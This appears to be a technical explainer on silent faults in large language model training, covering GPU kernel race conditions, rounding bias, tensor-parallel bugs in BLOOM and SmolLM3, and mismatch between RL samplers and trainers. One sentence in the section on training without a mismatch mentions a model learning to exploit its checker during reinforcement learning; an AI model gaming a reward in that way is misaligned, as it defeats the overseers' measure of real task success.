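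An earlier commentary, *Low-Precision Attention May Have Biased Rounding Errors* (苏, Su Jianlin, 2025), reports that the GPT-2 failure resembled problems in the training of Kimi K2, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also questions whether the rounding bias causes the collapse or is a symptom of one that has begun for other reasons, since the bias requires attention that already focuses on a few tokens. In the matched runs of the 450-million-weight model, accurate gradients were enough to prevent the extreme scores, which resolves the doubt for that model. The runs don't explain why layers 5 and 11 were affected and most others were not.

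Moonshot seems to have taken precautions in its next model, which has 2.8 trillion weights and also uses attention residuals (*Kimi K3*, 2026). According to Chen and colleagues, its developers keep the attention output in FP32 during training. This makes δ more accurate but does not stop the kernel from rounding the score gradients to BF16. Chen and colleagues rounded the output back to BF16 in their own tests of corrected outputs, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error an FP32 output would remove. Kimi K3 may also be less exposed than its size suggests, because only 24 of its 93 layers attend to the whole preceding text, by Raschka's count in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

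## Kernel bugs that fire only on rare inputs

The rounding faults in attention built up over many steps, but other kernels compute correctly for thousands of steps and then return a few wrong numbers because of what one batch contains. ByteDance ran into such a kernel while training a vision-language model on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, an alert flagged the gradient norm. Engineers spent five days repeating the run, toggling flags and swapping kernels, without making progress. Zhou and colleagues report that the cause was a race condition that had gone unnoticed in a PyTorch kernel for seven years.

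### How a race loses an update

A language model's embedding table has one row, a vector, for each token in its vocabulary. The forward pass looks up the row for every token in the text. In the backward pass, each occurrence of a token produces a gradient for that token's row, and the kernel has to add these gradients up. If a token occurs 40 times, its row should receive 40 contributions.

A GPU handles many of these contributions at once, and adding to a number in memory takes three operations: read the old value, add, and write the result. Suppose an entry of the gradient is 0 and two groups of threads, A and B, want to add 2 and 3 to it:

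1. A reads 0.
2. B reads 0.
3. A writes 0 + 2 = 2.
4. B writes 0 + 3 = 3.

The total should be 5, but A's update is gone. If B had read the entry a moment later, after A's write, the result would have been correct.

A race can also count an update twice. Many kernels first place contributions in shared memory, a small, fast memory shared by a block of threads. One group of threads writes a contribution to a slot, and another group adds it to the total. A barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for one another, should separate the two steps. Suppose the slot still holds the 2 from the previous round and the next contribution is 3. Without the barrier, the second group may read the slot before the 3 is written and add the 2 again instead, which makes the total 4 rather than 5.

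Atomic adds avoid these errors by performing the read, add and write as one indivisible operation. The order of the adds can still change a total through rounding, but only in its last few bits, whereas a race can drop a contribution of any size.

A forum post, *Potential data race on gpu with tensor advanced indexing*, gives a small example of colliding writes. The user's program wrote 50 rows into the same row of a matrix at once. One row was all 0s, one was all 1s, and so on up to 49. The result began with 35s and ended with 34s, so different parts of the row held values from different writes.

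Zhou and colleagues report that a custom embedding kernel at ByteDance read shared memory before the threads had synchronized, as in the example with the slot. They do not specify which operations collide in PyTorch's embedding kernel.

### A threshold chosen for speed

PyTorch has more than one way to compute the embedding gradient, and it selects one based on the number of token indices in the call. The kernel with the race condition runs only when there are at most 3,072 indices.

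Developers set this threshold by measuring speed. Older code, shown in PyTorch's *Optimization of the Embedding and Embedding-Bag CUDA Kernel*, switched kernels at 768 indices. A later change, PyTorch's *Increase token count threshold for calling thrust sort in embedding backward*, raised the threshold to 6,144 because the special kernel was mostly faster than the alternative up to that point. With 1,024 features per token on an A100, the special kernel took 0.39 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens and the alternative took 0.51, but for 65,536 tokens they took 4.01 and 1.39. A higher threshold sends more batches through the special kernel, so raising it purely for speed can also make the race more frequent.

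The threshold may help explain why the bug survived for seven years. A text model with micro-batches of 16,384 tokens, like those in OPEN-1B, would never reach the racy kernel. In a vision-language model, images can take up much of a sequence without using the embedding table, so the number of text tokens probably varied between micro-batches. Even below the threshold, the kernel went wrong only for what Zhou and colleagues call rare token patterns.

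A configuration specifies the sequence length and micro-batch size, but not how many text tokens each micro-batch will contain. Someone with the PyTorch source code and the exact data order could list the steps at which the racy kernel would run, but could not predict at which of them the threads would collide.

### From one GPU to the rest of the model

The run used tensor parallelism, which split the embedding table across several GPUs. At step 3,080, the kernel corrupted a few elements of the gradient for the part of the table on GPU 34. The loss and gradient norm for that step were the same as in a correct run. The optimizer then used the corrupted gradient to update the table.

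At step 3,081, the forward pass read the damaged rows, and the error spread to the other GPUs in the same tensor-parallel group and to the layers above. The gaps at this step were only 0.00001 in the loss and 0.0000016 in the gradient norm. By the time the loss curves visibly separated, most GPUs held wrong values.

The engineers' search failed partly because the symptoms appeared at different steps and in different layers each time they repeated the run. They also concentrated on the forward pass in which a symptom appeared, but the race had occurred in the preceding backward pass. Zhou and colleagues report the symptoms inconsistently, describing a spike in the gradient norm in their text but listing the norm as clean in their table of cases.

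The bug reappeared in a later run at around step 1,535. This time the engineers used OpGuard, which compares a run with a reference run bit for bit. It reported the first difference where the forward pass read the embedding table, because the version they had did not yet check fused backward kernels. Adding one line of code that intervened in the embedding gradient made the run deterministic again, and one more test identified the kernel. The engineers roughly estimated that the diagnosis took 15 minutes, which covers the time they spent looking at OpGuard's results but doesn't seem to include the replay.

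PyTorch's *Fix padding_idx in the new embedding cuda kernel* describes two other faults in the library's embedding gradient. The kernel wrongly dropped an index from its input, so one token's contribution went missing. It also ignored the setting for padding, the filler token whose row should receive no gradient. Neither fault involved a race, so the same input would presumably have given the same wrong gradient every time. The developers had to correct the unit test along with the kernel.

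In newer versions of PyTorch, correct embedding gradients can also vary between runs. In *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user traces the variation to a kernel that PyTorch now uses for some input shapes. A PyTorch developer replied that the library guarantees determinism only when users turn on deterministic mode. Without that mode, a difference in the embedding gradient between two runs is no longer good evidence of a bug.

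### The torch.sum bug at OpenAI

OpenAI staff described another rare bug in a 2025 public conversation about training GPT-4.5, then the company's largest model. The bug was in `torch.sum`, the PyTorch function that adds up the elements of an array. Their account is much less detailed than ByteDance's.

The team wrote most of its kernels in Triton, a language for GPU programs. For operations that mattered little, it fell back on PyTorch's versions, according to *GPT-4.5*, a web page of annotated quotations from the conversation. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the `torch.sum` bug as a problem with such a fallback. The bug was therefore in widely used code that the team had not written and had little reason to examine.

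A summary by Timewell adds that `torch.sum` accessed the wrong memory, but only for certain distributions of data and on certain code paths. Such a bug can cause both crashes and wrong results, because the GPU stops with an error if the address lies outside the memory the program may use, but otherwise the program reads an unrelated number and continues. Weights & Biases mentions silent errors that took the team a lot of work to isolate. In the excerpts, one speaker recalls a crash that came only once in a hundred or a thousand steps and was "very easy to dismiss". The speaker doesn't name `torch.sum` in that quotation, but the crash fits the description of the bug.

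The speaker credits the team's discipline in not accepting even a rare crash and continuing to look for its cause. At one crash per thousand steps, a run as long as OPEN-1B's would crash about 80 times. Engineers could finish the run by restarting from a checkpoint each time, but they would not know whether the bug had also returned wrong numbers at steps that did not crash.

### When a barrier is not enough

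Some races depend on timing inside the chip rather than on the tokens. *Race conditions in persistent kernels*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes one that comes from a separate unit in NVIDIA GPUs since the Hopper generation. This unit copies blocks of data into shared memory while the threads do other work.

A persistent kernel uses this copying unit in a loop. The unit loads a block, the threads read it, and the unit loads the next block into the same place. Programmers put a barrier between the read and the next load, and assumed that the old data was no longer needed after the barrier. But the barrier only orders the threads relative to one another. The copying unit runs independently, so its next load can overwrite the block before a thread's read has taken effect.

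To prevent this, every thread must also execute a fence, an instruction that orders the thread's reads relative to the copying unit. The fence has to come before the barrier. Otherwise, one thread can pass the barrier and start the next load before another has executed its fence.

Some of the team's kernels lacked the fence and occasionally returned wrong outputs. The team then found and fixed the same mistake in FBGEMM and torchao, two libraries of PyTorch kernels. NVIDIA's race detector, compute-sanitizer, had missed it. The post does not link the mistake to a damaged training run, but a simpler error of this kind did damage one at ByteDance. A Triton attention kernel used shared memory before a barrier, and its gradients drifted or occasionally became NaN.

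### Telling a bug from a broken chip

A rare kernel bug and a defective GPU can produce the same symptoms. The table shows four of the cases that Zhou and colleagues describe.

| Operation | Cause | What engineers saw | First wrong step | Diagnosis by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch embedding gradient | Race | Loss diverged | 3,080 | 5 days |
| Custom embedding gradient | Race | Drift, always from the same step | 220 | 8 days |
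| Triton attention gradient | Race | Occasional NaN or drift | 95 | 4 days |
| Routing of tokens | Defective chips | Crash from mismatched array shapes | 4,232 | 14 days |

Whether a fault recurs at the same step is only weak evidence of its cause. Zheng and colleagues' engineers began to suspect hardware when loss spikes moved from step to step between reruns, but the symptoms of the PyTorch embedding race, a software bug, also moved. The custom embedding kernel had a race too, yet its drift began at the same step each time, as one would expect from a deterministic bug.

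Observing a run more closely can hide both kinds of fault. When Zhou and colleagues used a tracer that forces the GPUs to synchronize, four of their 20 faults stopped occurring. Two of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied made fewer errors when the team recorded intermediate results.

Running the same operation on the same inputs on several machines is more informative. A bug that depends only on the data, such as the dropped index, should give the same wrong answer on all of them. A race can cause errors on any of them, but only some of the time. A defective chip causes errors only on its own machine, and perhaps rarely.

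The replay should keep the original scale as far as possible. One of ByteDance's failures occurred on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the smaller group didn't include the faulty machine. A smaller job also changes memory use and timing, which can make a race disappear. So a clean replay on fewer machines doesn't rule out a faulty machine or a race.

The location of a failure can also mislead engineers about its cause. In the routing case, an operation flipped one bit and sent a token to the wrong expert (a part of the model that processes only some of the tokens). The program crashed about 30 operations later. At first the crash occurred only in one pool of machines, which suggested a hardware fault, but the same operation later failed in another pool, which looks more like a bug. After stress-testing the operation, the engineers concluded that the hardware was at fault.

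Hardware and software faults can also be present at once. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes unexplained crashes in a search service at OpenAI. The service is not a training system, but its engineers also had to work out whether hardware or software was at fault. They ruled out hardware at first because the crashes came from several regions and types of machine. After days of studying individual crashes, they wrote a script that classified every crash from the previous year, and found two groups. Crashes with a shifted stack pointer, the register that tracks the program's place in its working memory, came from one region and had a clear starting date. They stopped when the team removed one physical machine, although weeks of stress tests had failed to reproduce the error on it. The other crashes were spread across many clusters and came from a race condition in an 18-year-old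 software library.

That race crashed the program if a timer signal arrived within a window of about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds while the program was handling an exception (an error that it catches and recovers from). The signal came about every 10⁻² seconds, so the chance of a crash was about 10⁻⁸ per exception. Bronson estimates that an overloaded machine handled 10,000 exceptions per second, which gives one crash every 10,000 seconds, or about three hours. The bug became visible only after the team changed the code that handles the signal and the load increased.

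Suppose a race condition corrupts one kernel call in 100 million, and each GPU calls the kernel six times per step. On one GPU, an error would occur about once in 17 million steps, so tests would be unlikely to catch it. On 1,000 GPUs, one would occur about every 17,000 steps, and a run of ordinary length would probably have several.

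## Bugs in how a model is split across GPUs

A model can train wrongly even when every kernel returns the right answer, because the code that divides the work among the GPUs can be wrong. Two runs had this kind of bug although their configurations were correct and their loss looked normal. In 2022, during the training of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, copies of the same weights on different GPUs drifted apart. In 2025, when Hugging Face was training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, parts of the model started from the same random numbers when they should have started from different ones.

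### Split weights and replicated weights

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across GPUs. BLOOM's training run combined it with data parallelism and pipeline parallelism. BigScience, the research collaboration that trained BLOOM, reports that one copy of the model took 48 GPUs and that the run had 384, enough for eight copies.

A very small feed-forward module shows how tensor parallelism works. Its input is (1, 2), and it has two neurons. Neuron 1 has incoming weights (1, 1), so it computes 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Neuron 2 has incoming weights (0, 2) and computes 4. The activation function (here ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each neuron then multiplies its result by its outgoing weights, which are (1, 2) for neuron 1 and (−1, 1) for neuron 2, and the module adds up the results:

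3 · (1, 2) + 4 · (−1, 1) = (3, 6) + (−4, 4) = (−1, 10)

With two GPUs, GPU 0 holds all the weights of neuron 1 and GPU 1 holds all the weights of neuron 2. Both receive the full input. GPU 0 computes (3, 6), GPU 1 computes (−4, 4), and the communication library adds these and gives both GPUs the total. Attention is split the same way, with half the heads on each GPU. Every layer needs such sums, so slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) recommend keeping the GPUs of a tensor-parallel group inside one machine.

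A normalization layer precedes each of these modules. It brings a token's features to a standard size, then multiplies each feature by a learned scale and, in BLOOM, adds a learned bias. Each GPU keeps a full copy of these learned values, because both GPUs need the complete normalized input and splitting the values would require extra communication and save almost no memory. BLOOM has 70 layers, with two normalizations per layer, and 14,336 features per token, so the scales and biases come to about 4 million numbers, or 0.002 per cent of the model.

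These replicated weights have to be the same on every GPU in the group, but training code doesn't normally enforce this. The scales all start at 1, every GPU computes the same gradient for them, and the optimizer applies the same update on every GPU, so the copies stay equal as long as this code is correct.

### BLOOM's copies drift apart

BigScience started the BLOOM training run on 11 March 2022, and it lasted three and a half months. The run used an optimizer from DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for distributed training. The optimizer was so new that BigScience's published notes list it as a development branch not yet merged into DeepSpeed's main code.

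*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that affected layers that tensor parallelism does not split. The optimizer clipped these layers' gradients only on the first GPU, so the other GPUs used the unclipped gradients.

This mistake is easy to make because clipping has two steps that treat replicated weights differently. To compute the norm of the whole gradient, the program has to count each replicated weight once, so it leaves out the copies on all GPUs but the first. It has to include every copy when it scales the gradient down. If it leaves out the same copies in this step too, only the first GPU's copy gets clipped. This is probably what happened, since the change DeepSpeed later made to the optimizer includes the note "Also clip all tp rank parameters" (a rank is a GPU's number within its group).

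Suppose a scale is 1 on both GPUs, its gradient is 0.4, and the norm of the whole gradient is 2, with a limit of 1. Clipping should halve the gradient to 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the simplest kind of optimizer, the two copies become

GPU 0: 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98

GPU 1: 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96

With AdamW the drift is subtler, because a constant factor of one half would cancel out when the optimizer divides one of its running averages by the square root of the other. But clipping shrinks the gradient at some steps but not others, which distorts the averages on the first GPU only.

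The loss did not get worse, because each copy of a scale feeds only the matrices on its own GPU. Those matrices adapted to that copy during training, so the divided model still worked. The problem would have appeared when someone merged the parts into a single file, to use the finished model or to continue training on a different number of GPUs. The file holds only one value per scale, and any value would be wrong for some of the matrices.

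Jiang and colleagues measured this effect by reproducing the bug in a small language model, with four GPUs in each tensor-parallel group. After 2,000 steps, merging raised the loss by 1.1 per cent on the validation set and 2.7 per cent on the test set. After 4,000 steps, the increases were 3.1 and 4.7 per cent. BLOOM's loss might have risen by a different amount, but the small model shows that the damage can grow the longer training runs before the merge.

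BLOOM's developers discovered the drift after 10 days, by luck, while investigating another error. How long the repair took is less clear, because Jiang and colleagues give different figures. They give nine further days in one part of their report, 12 days for diagnosis and repair in its introduction, and four days in their conference slides. The project's records fit the slides best, since the developers were working on a temporary patch on 24 and 25 March, two weeks after the start of the run.

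### The patch that doubled the weights

The patch, *Sync layer norm* (thomasw21, 2022), made the GPUs average their copies of each scale and bias at every forward pass. They had to repeat this because after each step the optimizer overwrites the BF16 weights from its FP32 copies, which had also drifted apart. The developers needed the patch until they could repair the FP32 copies.

The first version of the patch also had a bug. It computed the average by calling a function that adds up the copies, then dividing the sum by the number of GPUs, but the function overwrote the stored weights with the sum. With copies of 0.98 and 0.96, the layer would have correctly used the average, 0.97, but each GPU would have stored 1.94, and then 3.88 at the next forward pass. The mistake was exposed when a test that resumed training from a checkpoint crashed, and thomasw21 changed the patch to add up temporary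 copies instead.

DeepSpeed has since had other bugs of this kind. *Fix a convergence issues in TP topology caused by incorrect grad_norm* corrects the gradient norm itself. The code had packed split and replicated weights into one long array with a single label, so it had no way to distinguish the weights that should be counted once. Another DeepSpeed fix to the BF16 optimizer addresses gradients that should have been equal on two GPUs but differed just before the weight update. PyTorch's standard clipping function can't combine split and replicated weights, and the Kempner Institute's *Gradient utilities* documents extra code to work around this.

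### SmolLM3's shards start alike

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the training of SmolLM3, which was planned to run on 384 H100 GPUs for 11 trillion tokens. The run went smoothly for two days. At around 1 trillion tokens, the team compared its benchmark scores with those of SmolLM2, an earlier model with 1.7 billion weights, at the same point in its training. SmolLM3 scored lower, even though it was larger and had better data. Its loss was still falling and its scores were still improving, but more slowly than expected. Without SmolLM2's saved checkpoints, the team would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

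The team had tested every change to the architecture and the data in shorter runs, so it looked for differences in the training code. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, which SmolLM3 needed to split each layer across two GPUs, while SmolLM2 fitted on one. The shorter runs with the 3-billion-weight model had also used tensor parallelism, and their results had made sense, but those runs compared versions of SmolLM3 with each other. A bug that slowed every version by a similar amount wouldn't change which version did best.

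To isolate the cause, the team trained a model of SmolLM2's size with SmolLM3's architecture, data and settings, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The run with tensor parallelism had consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores. They then compared the weights of the two runs and found that both GPUs in each tensor-parallel group had used the same random seed. A seed determines the sequence of random numbers a program draws. GPUs that hold different parts of a matrix need different seeds, or they fill those parts with the same initial numbers.

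In the two-neuron example, the same seed would give neuron 2 the weights of neuron 1, (1, 1) and (1, 2). The output would be

3 · (1, 2) + 3 · (1, 2) = (6, 12)

A single neuron with outgoing weights (2, 4) could do the same. The two neurons would also receive the same gradients, so the optimizer would keep them identical. Hugging Face reports that the initial weights were correlated and that this hurt convergence, but not whether such pairs stayed identical through a trillion tokens of training. If they did, SmolLM3 had only about half as many distinct neurons as its configuration specified, which would explain why it did no better than a model little more than half its size.

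Within a day of noticing the low scores, the team found the bug and fixed it by adding each GPU's rank to the seed. Afterwards, runs with and without tensor parallelism matched in loss and benchmark scores. To check for other hidden faults, the team also trained 3-billion-weight models with the old and the new recipe, and both now beat SmolLM2.

Hugging Face then restarted the run from the beginning, discarding about 9 per cent of the planned training, because it expected the faulty model to end up about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the training cost. BigScience had been able to continue from its damaged weights because averaging brings drifted copies back together. There is no equally simple way to make duplicated neurons different after a trillion tokens while keeping what the model has learned.

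### Two rules that nobody checked

The BLOOM bug broke the rule that copies of a replicated weight must stay equal, and the SmolLM3 bug broke the rule that the parts of a split matrix must start with different values. Checking either rule would have taken little work. BLOOM's replicated scales and biases take up about 8 megabytes in BF16, and each GPU could have sent the others a short hash of the ones it held. For SmolLM3, comparing the first few weights on two GPUs before the first step would have been enough.

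A check has to distinguish replicated weights from split ones, because replicated weights should be identical across GPUs and split weights should differ. When Jiang and colleagues tested the statement "weights are equal across GPUs" on data from a small run, it was false 38 times for every time it was true, since tensor parallelism splits most of a layer's weights. A programmer who saw those numbers might well discard the rule. Random seeds require the same distinction. SmolLM3's fix gives every GPU its own seed, which is right for split matrices but would be wrong for a replicated weight with a random starting value. Normalization scales are replicated too, but the seed doesn't affect them because they start at 1.

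BLOOM's training code depended on two libraries to handle split and copied weights correctly. The model code followed the design of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training library, which determined which weights were split across GPUs and which were copied. The optimizer, which came from DeepSpeed according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, had to handle each weight accordingly. The copies would stay equal if both libraries were correct, so there was no obvious reason for either library to compare them.

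Some comparisons that engineers already make would have missed the BLOOM bug. All eight copies of the model ran the same optimizer code, so GPUs in the same position within each copy would have held matching values. SDCHunter, which finds defective chips by comparing such copies, would have found no mismatch. Repeating the run would also have reproduced the drift.

Hugging Face did not think to test tensor parallelism separately because it seemed to work. Both teams judged their training code mainly by whether the model was learning, and both models were learning. In *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) argue that this is still normal practice and that training teams depend on noisy, occasional measurements. They have an interest in making this argument because they develop TrainCheck, a program that works out rules from small runs and checks whether large runs follow them.

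### What surveys of training bugs find

Jiang and colleagues also collected 88 silent errors in neural network training, from large and small projects. Seventy came from GitHub issues, 16 from forums and two from reports on industrial training runs. The table shows where the causes lay.

| Location of the cause | Share of 88 silent errors |
|---|---|
| User code | 32% |
| Training framework | 32% |
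| Mathematical operations | 12% |
| Hardware and drivers | 12% |
| Compiler | 8% |
| Other | 4% |

Most of these errors produced a worse or incorrect model. The shares depend heavily on the sampling, because Jiang and colleagues kept only well-documented cases with a known cause. Defective chips are probably underrepresented, since few users can prove that a GPU multiplied wrongly. Unnoticed errors are missing from the sample.

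Yu and Niu (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, study 308 resolved bugs in the libraries DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. They find causes that hardly exist in single-GPU programs, such as mistakes in how the library allocates work and how GPUs communicate. But their sample includes bugs that crash the program as well as silent ones, so the total doesn't show how many silent bugs these libraries contain.

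*TTrace* (2025) warns that a distributed program with a silent bug may produce loss and gradient-norm curves that resemble those of a correct program. *Plumbline* (2026) supports this with data on 61 training problems, 32 of them silent, recording which kind of check found each one first. Convergence checks were the first to find 21 problems, but only one of those was silent. Checks that compare each part of the training program with a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems.

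*Plumbline* describes one group of problems that appears when a run resumes from a checkpoint. The program loads each part of the saved state separately, and one part, such as the position in the data or an embedding table split across GPUs, can load incorrectly. Training then continues without an error message.

Rounding can also stop weights from updating. With AdamW, BF16 weights and a learning rate of 0.000005, 92 per cent of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step kept their old value, and the loss looked normal. For a weight near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. AdamW typically changes a weight by about the learning rate, which is far less than half that distance, so the result rounds back to the old value.

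## Training and sampling programs that disagree in reinforcement learning

The faults described so far arose within a single training program. In reinforcement learning, the training and sampling programs can both work as designed and still ruin a run, because they compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

Developers use reinforcement learning after pre-training, often to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and the optimizer makes the tokens of the better answers more probable. Writing the answers is often the slowest part, according to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on MiniMax's reasoning model. A model must write one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Most teams therefore use two programs.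 The sampler, an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, writes the answers quickly. The trainer, which uses a framework such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the updates and passes the new weights back to the sampler.

The training and sampling programs implement the same formula with different kernels, different orders of summation and often a different division of the model across GPUs. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, an open model. After the model had begun a solution with "The problem states", the most probable next token was "that" in the sampler but a colon followed by a blank line in the trainer, with the same weights and text.

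### How a small gap compounds

Suppose the trainer assigns an answer y the probability π(y). The basic update rule follows the average of

R(y) · ∇ log π(y)

where R(y) is the score and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more probable. The average should run over answers drawn from π itself, which makes the training "on-policy". But the answers come from the sampler, which draws them with slightly different probabilities μ(y), so the training is off-policy and the average is biased.

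Weighting each answer by the importance ratio π(y)/μ(y) removes this bias. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the sampler writes each half the time, while the trainer gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the weighted average is

0.5 × 1.2 × (first answer) + 0.5 × 0.8 × (second answer)

which counts the answers at 0.6 and 0.4, as it should.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the ratios multiply too. The table shows the ratio for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

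| Gap per token | All gaps in the same direction | Gaps in random directions (typical) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 21,000 | 1.4 |

A mismatch on a single token can have the same effect. If the trainer assigns one token ten times the probability that the sampler does, the ratio for the whole answer is multiplied by ten.

### Off-policy without anyone noticing

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew wide attention to the problem in August 2025. They loaded the same weights into vLLM and FSDP and compared the probabilities of the same tokens. For certain tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0, a much larger gap than the small rounding differences that had caused most of the concern. Any run that combined the two programs was therefore off-policy, even if its configuration specified an on-policy algorithm.

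They first suspected vLLM and patched it, among other things to make it return the exact probabilities it had sampled from. The remedy they settled on leaves both programs alone and corrects the update. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by that token's ratio, up to a fixed limit C:

min(πₜ/μₜ, C)

They tested the correction on a model with 32 billion weights, using 32 H100 GPUs. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the workshop version of their work, reports that it improved ordinary BF16 training. Several reinforcement learning libraries added the correction within three weeks. One of them, verl, now documents the sampler's and trainer's probabilities as two separate policies.

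MiniMax had encountered the mismatch earlier, while training MiniMax-M1. The reward did not increase, and the team found that the trainer and the sampler gave clearly different probabilities for the same tokens. The team compared the two programs layer by layer and traced most of the error to large values in the output layer, which turns the model's last internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

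Rounding errors in the output layer matter a good deal because softmax exponentiates the scores. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 1/8 apart, so rounding can shift a score in that range by up to 1/16. That changes the token's odds by up to 6 per cent, since e^(1/16) is about 1.06. MiniMax switched the output layer to FP32, which raised the correlation between the training and sampling probabilities from above 0.9 to above 0.99, and the reward began to rise.

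The problem had not appeared in trials on smaller models with ordinary attention. The repair, an FP32 output layer, does not always work. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites later experiments in which training still collapsed with it.

### When rounding changes a choice

The mismatch is worse in models that make discrete choices. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token only to the few experts (alternative feed-forward modules) with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.5001 and 0.5000, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and then different weights process the token.

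*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on the final scores. In a model without experts, the differences between sampler and trainer were small and consistent with BF16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were just as small, but some were very large, and these were more common when the sampler and trainer had chosen different experts in more layers. Some teams avoid mismatched choices by recording the sampler's experts and making the trainer use the same ones.

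GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses a form of attention in which each token first selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and then attends only to those. Z.ai could not store all 2,048 choices for every token and send them to the trainer, because that would take far too much space and communication.

*GLM-5* (2026) reports that with nondeterministic top-k selection kernels, performance fell drastically after only a few steps of reinforcement learning. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, also dropped sharply. Switching to PyTorch's `torch.topk`, which is deterministic but slightly slower, solved the problem. The report doesn't explain where the nondeterminism came from, but one plausible source is ties at the cut-off, where a parallel kernel may keep whichever token its threads reach first.

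The account includes no reward curves or other measurements, so it shows that the kernel mattered but not by how much. The successful run also depended on two other precautions. The team froze the part of the model that scores the earlier tokens, and dropped tokens whose importance ratio was below 1/2 or above 2.

### Why other people's requests change an answer

A trainer can't match a sampler that gives different results for the same request. Inference engines often do this, even though their kernels are usually deterministic. Thinking Machines attributes most of the variation to changes in batch size. The engine processes many requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how many other users are sending requests at the time.

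The batch size affects how a kernel divides its sums, and therefore the order of addition. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute complete results on its own. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits individual sums among several cores and then adds the parts. In attention, for example, a new token may require a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens. A kernel may split this sum into four parts of 250 to use four cores, but leave it whole under a heavier load.

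A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, it can split the tokens into parts of a fixed length instead of a fixed number of parts. It would always split 1,000 tokens into parts of 256, 256, 256 and 232, however many cores are free. For matrix products, the simplest method is to cut up the matrices the same way for all batch sizes.

Thinking Machines prompted Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

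The new kernels were slower. An 8-billion-weight model on one GPU took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with ordinary vLLM and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 60 per cent longer than with ordinary vLLM. The matrix kernel alone had about 20 per cent lower performance than cuBLAS. Thinking Machines had done little to optimise speed, so these figures do not show how small the slowdown could become.

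### Training without a mismatch

A badly chosen learning rate can also make reinforcement learning collapse, as can a model that learns to exploit the checker. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces a sampler called VeXact to isolate the effect of the mismatch. VeXact uses the trainer's model code and batch-invariant kernels, so both programs return identical probabilities.

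The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems with a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch of answers. With vLLM as the sampler, the reward rose at first but fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. The score on separate competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact as the sampler, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753, and the competition score kept rising and reached 0.534. Since the runs differed only in the sampler, this is good evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse on its own.

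GRPO is a widely used algorithm that usually makes several updates from the same batch. It limits how far each token's probability can move from its old value. The old value can come from the sampler, or the trainer can recompute it. The team tested both options on a model with 1.7 billion weights.

When the trainer recomputed the old values, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps and was close to zero after step 1,665. During the first decline, the usual measures of distance between the old and new policies looked the same as in the healthy run. These measures compared the trainer only with itself, so they did not reflect its mismatch with the sampling program.

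With the sampler's values, the distance did increase visibly, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4. According to the team, the gradient improves the model as the trainer computes it, but some of these improvements disappear when the sampler runs the same weights. In a check over the first ten steps of another run, the probabilities of 17.3 per cent of tokens moved in the opposite direction to the way the update was meant to move them. With VeXact, none did, and the reward in the main test stayed around 0.93. Runs with two other random seeds gave the same result. All these experiments used mathematics problems, and the largest model had 30 billion weights.

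### Making the programs agree bit for bit

The VeXact runs are also the best evidence for removing the mismatch altogether. Thinking Machines had reported a similar experiment in 2025, but it gives no reason to prefer exact agreement over correcting for the mismatch. Training was smooth both when the sampler and trainer agreed bit for bit and when the team kept the mismatch and weighted the updates by the importance ratio. When the mismatch was left uncorrected, the loss spiked around step 318 and the reward collapsed.

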